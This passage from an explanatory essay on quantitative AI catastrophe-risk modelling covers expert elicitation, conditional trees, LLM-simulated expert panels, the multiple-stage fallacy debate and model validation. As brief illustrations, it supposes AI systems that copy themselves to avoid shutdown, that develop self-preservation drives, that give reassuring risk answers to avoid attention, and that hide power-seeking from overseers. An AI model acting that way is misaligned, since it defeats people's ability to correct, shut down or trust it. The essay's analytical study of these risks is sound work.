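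Another simple step is to collect everyone's first estimate before the group talks. Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. If each of n experts typically misses by σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average typically misses by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If nine experts each miss by 9 percentage points, their average misses by 3 points when their errors are unrelated and by 6.7 points when the correlation between errors is 0.5. Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 how discussion can raise that correlation. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let some see the others' estimates. Those students' answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group.

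In the Delphi method, experts give their own answers before they see the group's anonymous answers. This is meant to keep the benefits of both independence and discussion. The method usually improves accuracy, but it can't remove a bias that everyone shares, and agreement in the last round may only mean that people moved towards the middle.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to weight experts' judgements by how well they answer test questions. Each expert answers the real questions and also test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts answer the test questions with ranges, and the analyst scores them on how often their ranges contain the true answer and how narrow the ranges are. Experts with high scores get more weight, and those with very low scores may get none.

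Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. The weighted average beat a simple average in 26 of the 33. It did better because its ranges were more informative, but the simple average was slightly better calibrated. The weaker calibration is a drawback for catastrophe models, where ranges are already too narrow. AI modellers would also have to find suitable test questions. They could ask when a system will reach a given benchmark score, but someone who forecasts benchmarks well may know little about how governments respond to a warning incident.

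Forecasting tournaments use a related approach. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock describes giving more weight to the recent forecasts of people with good records, then pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. Without the push, the average is too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the information. Forecasters can use earlier results to decide how far to push, but for a catastrophe there are none. The choice matters a great deal. Squaring the odds, for example, turns a 10% chance into 1.2%.

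Training helps somewhat. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a programme in one such tournament that took less than an hour a year and calls it a rare case of training that reduced bias. Some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning, such as starting from how often similar events had happened. Others learned to develop scenarios and were reminded that the probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 100%, a rule that Tetlock's experts on Canada had broken.

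Analysts can also show experts where their answers conflict, and people often accept the correction. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students playing for real money bet on a sequence of six rolls of a coloured die rather than a shorter sequence contained in it, even though the shorter one had to be more likely. When the researchers showed another group an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument. A similar argument was much less convincing in a different problem, about a woman whose description suggested she was a feminist.

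Pointing out the conflict doesn't show which number is wrong. The expert who gave loss of control a 5% chance and the whole AI story 8% could raise the first figure or lower the second. Gordon leaves this choice to the participants. A program that corrects the answers without consulting the expert can badly distort them. The French nuclear study's software raised one of an expert's estimates from 10% to 54%, when the expert might have preferred to change the overall figure of 70%.

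### Who gets asked about AI

Published estimates of AI risk span almost the whole range of probabilities, so a modeller could get nearly any result by choosing which experts to consult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero.

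Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can simply switch off a system that misbehaves. The other group sees future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

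| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that outperforms the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

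The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation but differ widely about the off switch. In the AI story, this suggests they would disagree less about whether a system has harmful goals than about whether people lose control once it does. A modeller who knew this could spend more of a workshop on the question of losing control.

Every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, for which Field carried out the survey.

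Field also emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 experts are worried about AI and 30% of them answer a survey, while only 5% of the other 800 do. The response rate is 10%, but 60 of the 100 replies come from worried experts, who are only a fifth of the group. Worried researchers could instead be underrepresented if they are tired of surveys. A larger sample with the same response pattern would have the same bias.

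The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the survey's table.) Field concludes that explaining such concepts should come first. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, so the same correlation would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind.

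AI researchers may not be the right people to ask about every variable. Tetlock recalls in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that specialists in world politics had seldom forecast better than well-informed generalists, but that experts on nuclear proliferation unexpectedly did. In a model of AI catastrophe, a machine-learning researcher may know most about harmful goals, while a former regulator may be a better judge of oversight. An expert can fill in one table of a Bayesian network without judging the others, so a modeller could invite different people for each.

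### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, has tried to find out which near-term events would change people's minds about AI risk. Experts build what the institute calls a conditional tree by suggesting events that could happen within a few years. They estimate how likely each event is, and how likely a catastrophe would be with and without it. The most useful events are those that should change the estimated risk of catastrophe most, taking into account how likely the events are.

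Suppose an expert gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. One possible event is that outside testers find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. The expert gives this a 20% chance and would then raise the risk to 26%. For the figures to be coherent, the risk without the event must be

(0.10 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.8 = 6%.

The estimate will therefore move by 16 points or by 4, an average of 6.4 points. A more dramatic event with a 1% chance might raise the risk to 60%, but its average effect would be only about 1 point, so the first event is the better one to ask about.

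Like the other methods, conditional trees use probabilities that are opinions, and the experts can leave out important events. The branches also describe evidence rather than causes, so forbidding the test in this example would prevent the event without making anyone safer. The main advantage of conditional trees is that forecasters can score the first part of the tree within a few years.

Still, the disagreement may not end soon. In a related project, the institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, both close to where they had started. The participants found few questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would close much of the gap.

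Averaging the two groups' estimates produces a figure that neither group believes. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. A modeller could instead build the model twice, once with each group's answers, to see whether the same intervention comes out best both times.

### Language models as experts

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, simulate experts to avoid the problem of real ones getting tired. One language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider world. It chooses 15 variables with three states each and fills in a cross-impact balance matrix. Ross and Ross instruct the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but require them to settle on one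 answer for each item and explain it.

That matrix has 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5 that determines how much the score varies in later simulations. Few human panels would finish that many. The program can also repeat the workshop with a different panel, and it keeps a complete transcript, so a critic can look up the reason for any score. But the transcript is more than 250,000 words long and would take about 17 hours to read, so probably no one will read most of the reasons.

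The same model plays all five experts, so their opinions are not independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 4% compared with using one expert. Running the workshop again mostly tests whether the model gives consistent answers. Ross and Ross mention using a different AI model for each expert, which might help, but models trained on much the same text will still share many errors. The confidence ratings come from the same source as the scores, so if the model is overconfident, the later simulations will vary too little.

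Comparisons between language models and people give mixed results. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions about current events and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. The models tended to give probabilities that were too high, which is consistent with a bias towards answering yes. Those questions had answers within months, so a modeller could correct for such a bias. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, human and simulated experts differed widely, but nobody knows the right answers, so we can't tell which group was wrong. A modeller who replaced one group with the other would still get a different result.

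If a language model's estimate of AI risk agrees with a published one, that is weak confirmation, because the model has learned about the subject largely from what people have written. Its developer has also trained it in how to discuss AI risk, and may have a commercial interest in the answer. AI can also influence the questions. Field used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews, and turned the top nine into the survey's statements.

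The circularity is most serious for the variable that matters most in the AI story. Suppose that a system without harmful goals would call the risk low 70% of the time, and that one with harmful goals would do so 95% of the time to avoid attention. If harmful goals have a 20% chance to begin with, a reassuring answer raises it:

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 25%.

With these invented numbers, the reassurance slightly raises the estimated risk. Asking a different company's model would help if the two systems' goals were unrelated, but not if similar training had given both the same fault.

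Modellers can still use simulated panels for work that people can check. A language model could suggest missing variables, for instance, since a human can judge each suggestion. It could also fill in a matrix of 1,890 entries while human experts independently score 50 of them, chosen at random. If the two sets of scores differ widely, the modeller will know not to rely on the language model's other 1,840 scores.

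## False precision and how to check a model without a catastrophe

False precision means stating a result more exactly than the evidence allows. The Bayesian network for the AI story put the chance of lost control at 1.96%. The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence wouldn't justify three digits, because nobody knows the chance of harmful goals to within a factor of two. Rounding to 2% hardly helps, since a reader will still assume that 0.2% and 20% are ruled out. Ranges can also be falsely precise, as the error margins in the Reactor Safety Study were.

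### Wrong inputs and wrong structure

Touzet and colleagues separate estimation error from approximation error. Estimation error comes from limited data about a quantity, so more data usually reduces it. Approximation error comes from the model's simplifications and remains however much data the modeller collects. In the AI story, we may be unsure about an input, such as whether harmful goals have a 10% or a 40% chance, or about the model's structure, such as whether the race also causes harmful goals.

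Analysts often express uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from a range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of results reflects only the inputs. The AI story's network contains four zeros, because its analyst believed that people never lose control of a system with harmless goals. If the chance of an accident with such a system were actually 2.5%, accidents would add 0.8 × 2.5% = 2 percentage points and double the risk. A simulation that multiplied every input by a random factor would not reveal this, because the four zeros would remain zero in every run.

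### How errors combine

Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and an analyst gives each a 40% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all six is 0.4⁶, or 0.41%. Each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

A convenient assumption is that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An estimate is then as likely to be at least double the true value as to be half of it or less. As with the reactor estimates, the product is much less certain if the errors are shared. It is uncertain by a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5, for unrelated errors and 2⁶ = 64 for identical ones. In general, if any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the factor for n steps is

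2^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Factor | Range for the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0.075% to 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.037% to 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0.017% to 9.8% |
| 1 | 64 | 0.0064% to 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 doubles the top of the range.

Estimates about AI probably share a good deal of error. The same person often supplies all of them, and their general view of how fast AI will improve or how competent governments are affects their estimates for nearly every step. The steps may also depend on the same AI capabilities, as in the five-step cyberattack.

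Estimating the 45 correlations among ten parameters would not necessarily help. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop report that the extra numbers can be so uncertain that estimating them defeats the purpose, and they see this as a practical reason to use fewer parameters.

### The dispute over multiplying steps

Some critics think long chains of steps mislead people even before anyone considers error ranges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, described the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him a 25% chance, but his chance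 on prediction markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three habits for multi-step probability estimates that come out too low. People judge later steps by how things look today instead of assuming the earlier steps have already happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

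The first habit is the mistake that made the five-step cyberattack look too unlikely, and the error grows with the length of the chain. In the six-step example, suppose all the steps have the same chance, which is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 80%. The chance of all six steps is then 8.9%, more than 20 times the 0.4% that results from using 40% for every step. To get 8.9% by multiplying, the analyst would have to estimate each step given that the earlier ones had happened, which raises the estimates from about 47% for the first step to 79% for the last.

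*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) analyses the same error for AI agents that have to complete a chain of steps. For two steps with chances p and q and a correlation of ρ,

P(both) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If two steps each have a 40% chance of happening and their correlation is 0.5, the chance of both happening is 28%, compared with 16% if they were independent. When the steps are parts of a useful task, assuming independence gives a cautious estimate of an agent's reliability. In a catastrophe model the steps lead to harm, so this assumption understates the danger.

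Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises. He argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. Six steps then give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. His own estimates for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. He got 69% for the six-premise version and thought both totals were too low.

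That eight-point difference is evidence that the number of steps matters, though it is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%. If he had been moving his estimate for each step towards 50%, the shorter chain should have given a higher figure, unless he adjusted it to match. Missing routes don't explain the gap either, if Carlsmith is right. He doubted that they accounted for more than half of the total risk, so including them would at most roughly double his estimate.

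Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. For such claims, a forecaster should multiply the probabilities. Where a hidden factor makes several steps likely together, he would make that factor a premise, much like a common cause in a Bayesian network.

Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the general method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. He points out that he made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps, but concedes that it is hard to imagine oneself fully into a surprising future. He also notes that businesses routinely use this method to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and that it works much better than guessing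 the total. However, a business can count how many people reach each step and how many continue, while an AI modeller has to estimate each step by imagining that the earlier ones have happened.

A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog recently used five stages to estimate a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power through misaligned AI, and explained that each stage's probability was conditional on the others. Max Harms, also of MIRI, replied that calling the probabilities conditional doesn't ensure that they have been adjusted enough. Harms also shows that the same error can exaggerate a risk. If someone gives humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, the chance of disaster over the century comes out at 63%.

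The direction of the bias depends on whether the modeller divides the disaster or the escape into steps. A quick test is to do both and compare the totals. Soares suggests something similar, using an example in which survival might require enough time, an easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, just as a disaster might happen by a route the model leaves out.

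Someone who announces 5% without listing the steps has still assumed something about whether companies will build dangerous systems and whether anyone could stop them. Those unstated assumptions may be just as badly conditioned, and nobody else can find the mistake. The product rule itself is correct, so critics should look for a particular estimate that is too low or a route that is missing.

### For and against numbers

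Touzet and colleagues give four reasons to quantify AI risks. Numbers make it easier to compare scenarios and to weigh risks against benefits. They show at which step AI adds most to the danger, and where further research would most reduce uncertainty. They let people attach a confidence level to an estimate. Touzet and colleagues do not claim that numerical methods are more accurate, and they warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving too much weight to anything expressed as a number.

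Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate a probability. They argue that multiplying general factors such as capability, autonomy and access would hide differences between kinds of danger. For example, criminals can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, so a low autonomy score would wrongly lower the estimate of that risk. They write the gap between AI's capabilities and people's means of controlling it as a subtraction, but caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so putting numbers into the formula would give a meaningless result.

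A single total can also hide how much it depends on what people do. The blogger's 2.6% includes a 60% chance that people notice a near miss and shut the dangerous AI down. If the low figure led officials to relax and nobody shut the AI down, the other estimates would give 6.5%.

Most of these objections apply to the total probability, but most of the advantages come from the numbers for individual steps. A modeller can keep much of the benefit by publishing those numbers prominently and giving the total a wide range, or omitting the total if no decision depends on it.

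### Ranges, sensitivity tests and several models

When the evidence is poor, an order-of-magnitude estimate may be the most precise one that anyone can defend. Participants in the workshop favoured combining several weak sources of evidence to reach at least that precision, and many doubted that more detail would help. More detailed models need more numbers, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such models can give "a false sense of accuracy" while depending heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. An honest summary of the six-step example would be "probably below 10%, and possibly far below 1%".

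A sensitivity test shows which inputs create the width of a range. The analyst changes one input at a time and recalculates. In the network for the AI story, this gives:

| Input | Values tried | Chance of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 5% to 50% | 0.49% to 4.90% |
| Lost control, given harmful goals, weak oversight and no incident | 10% to 60% | 1.16% to 3.16% |
| Incident, given harmful goals | 20% to 80% | 2.58% to 1.34% |
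| Race | 20% to 80% | 1.55% to 2.37% |
| Incident, given harmless goals | 1% to 30% | 1.96% throughout |

An analyst with money for one study should probably spend it on studying harmful goals. The last input matters for some questions, even though it seems not to matter here. If people have just seen an incident, the same change lowers the risk from 4.3% to 1.4%, because incidents that are common among harmless systems are weak evidence of harmful goals.

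Changing one input at a time can miss effects that arise only when inputs change together. Shapley values account for these effects by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose the number of attackers doubles and their success rate triples, so that losses rise from 1 to 6. If the number of attackers changes first, it adds 1 and the success rate then adds 4. If the success rate changes first, it adds 2 and the number of attackers then adds 3. On average, the number of attackers accounts for 2 of the increase and the success rate for 3.

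The workshop report proposes repeating this calculation with different experts' answers. If the order of importance stays the same, the model is at least internally coherent. This check offers some protection against bad inputs but cannot detect an arrow missing from the model. Sienicki and Sienicki add that sensitivity analysis needs a model already constrained by evidence, because otherwise the ranges tested are guesses.

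To examine a model's structure, analysts need to compare its results with those of other models, as climate scientists do. In weather forecasting, Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models with better records and produces well-calibrated forecasts. Catastrophe models have no such records, so the weights would be another matter of opinion. Analysts may learn more by keeping the results separate and finding out which assumption makes them differ.

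### When a ranking is enough

Workshop participants valued models that agree on the best intervention even when their total risk estimates differ. Such agreement is expected when the models differ only in a number that multiplies the risk under every intervention. In the AI story, if the chance of harmful goals is m, guaranteeing strong oversight lowers the risk to 0.03m and preventing the race lowers it to 0.064m, so strong oversight is the better intervention whether m is 2% or 40%.

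This works only while the uncertain quantity affects both options equally. Once the network had an arrow from the race to harmful goals, strong oversight was only slightly better than preventing the race, with a 0.60% chance of catastrophe against 0.64%. Changing the chance of harmful goals from 30% to 31% with a race, and from 10% to 9% without one, makes preventing the race the better option, at 0.58%. No expert could tell 9% from 10%, so the modeller should report a tie.

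A stable ranking of safeguards also can't show whether a system is safe enough. A law might forbid releasing an AI system with more than a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a billion-dollar disaster. If one model's estimate is one in 100 and another's is one in 10,000, better monitoring may rank as the best safeguard in both, but the regulator still doesn't know whether to allow the release. The ranking doesn't show whether monitoring is worth the money either, since halving a tiny risk may cost more than it saves.

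Jackson and colleagues propose that cyber thresholds be quantitative, even under uncertainty, so that people can tell when a system is getting close to one. Existing rules are seldom fully quantitative. According to the workshop report, California's SB 53 gives numbers for the harm (more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but not for how likely the harm must be. The report concludes that enforcing thresholds may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, while lower bounds may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

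### Checking a model before the outcome is known

Workshop participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Nobody can test these models against catastrophes, so the report uses a lower standard, which is whether a model gives decision makers enough information to choose reasonably. Several partial checks can each catch different faults.

Modellers can score forecasts about the early variables, such as oversight, within a few years. Suppose one model gives each of five developers a 60% chance of releasing a system without independent review by the end of 2028, and another gives each a 20% chance. If three of them do so, the result favours the first model by nearly seven to one, assuming the developers decide independently. The ratio would be smaller if they copy one another.

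The workshop report contains little about scoring forecasts of this kind. It mentions ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters, but notes that the project has not yet covered the specialised technical questions most relevant to AI risk. Participants were also unsure whether good general forecasters could judge how much an AI system helps at one step of an attack.

The report recommends backtesting, which means checking what a model would have predicted for past incidents smaller than a catastrophe. It also lists several obstacles: sources disagree widely about damage, near misses are poorly documented, and vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI everywhere, nobody will be able to observe what they would have achieved without it.

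Extrapolating from small incidents to large ones adds more uncertainty. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year that cost about $1 million each, and incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. A $10 billion incident would then happen about once a century. If incidents became only five times rarer, one would happen about every six years. A record of mostly small incidents may not be enough to tell which rate is right.

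Loss of control may not follow any such pattern. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect. Visible incidents could therefore become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Soares doubts there will be many large but survivable disasters, because he thinks few systems could cause one without also being able to kill everyone. In that case, a model could pass every backtest on small incidents and still be wrong about catastrophes.

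Repeatability is easier to test. Several teams could independently build models from the same story and the same definition of lost control. Each team could then put the other teams' numbers into its own diagram. Suppose team A's diagram gives a 2% chance of lost control with its own numbers and 2.5% with team B's, while team B's diagram gives 8% with its own numbers and 7% with team A's. The diagrams would then explain most of the disagreement, and the teams would know to discuss the arrows rather than the percentages.

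The workshop report doesn't describe such an experiment. It recommends that an organisation that helps build a model should not audit it later, and it warns that results from different kinds of model are hard to compare. One suggestion is for teams to share standard components, such as a common list of an attacker's steps. This would make the models easier to compare, but agreement between them would be weaker evidence that they are right, because an error in a shared component would appear in every model that used it.

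Consistent answers from one source are even weaker evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which a language model simulated experts and used each of two similar benchmarks to estimate AI's effect on attacks. The paired estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, but the model's estimates still differed widely from those of human experts.

Experiments can test single steps of a model. In an uplift study, researchers randomly give some novices access to an AI system and compare how well novices with and without access complete a task, such as a hacking challenge. The workshop report suggests comparing the results with the model's predictions before adding them to the model. If 14 of 50 novices with AI succeed, the true rate is probably between about 16% and 42%. That result would be strong evidence against a model that predicted 70%, but it could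 not distinguish a prediction of 20% from one of 35%.

This seems the most practical check for cyberattacks, and the report calls it underexplored. For loss of control, researchers could run drills to see whether overseers use their authority to stop a system. But testing the parts doesn't test how they combine, as the example with two coin tosses showed.

Jackson and colleagues consider documenting assumptions more manageable than validation. Modellers would record the assumption behind every number, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. They would review the model on fixed dates and also whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system. For the AI story, the record would include why the diagram has no arrow from the race to harmful goals. If a study then linked hurried training to harmful goals, the modellers would revisit the diagram at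 once.
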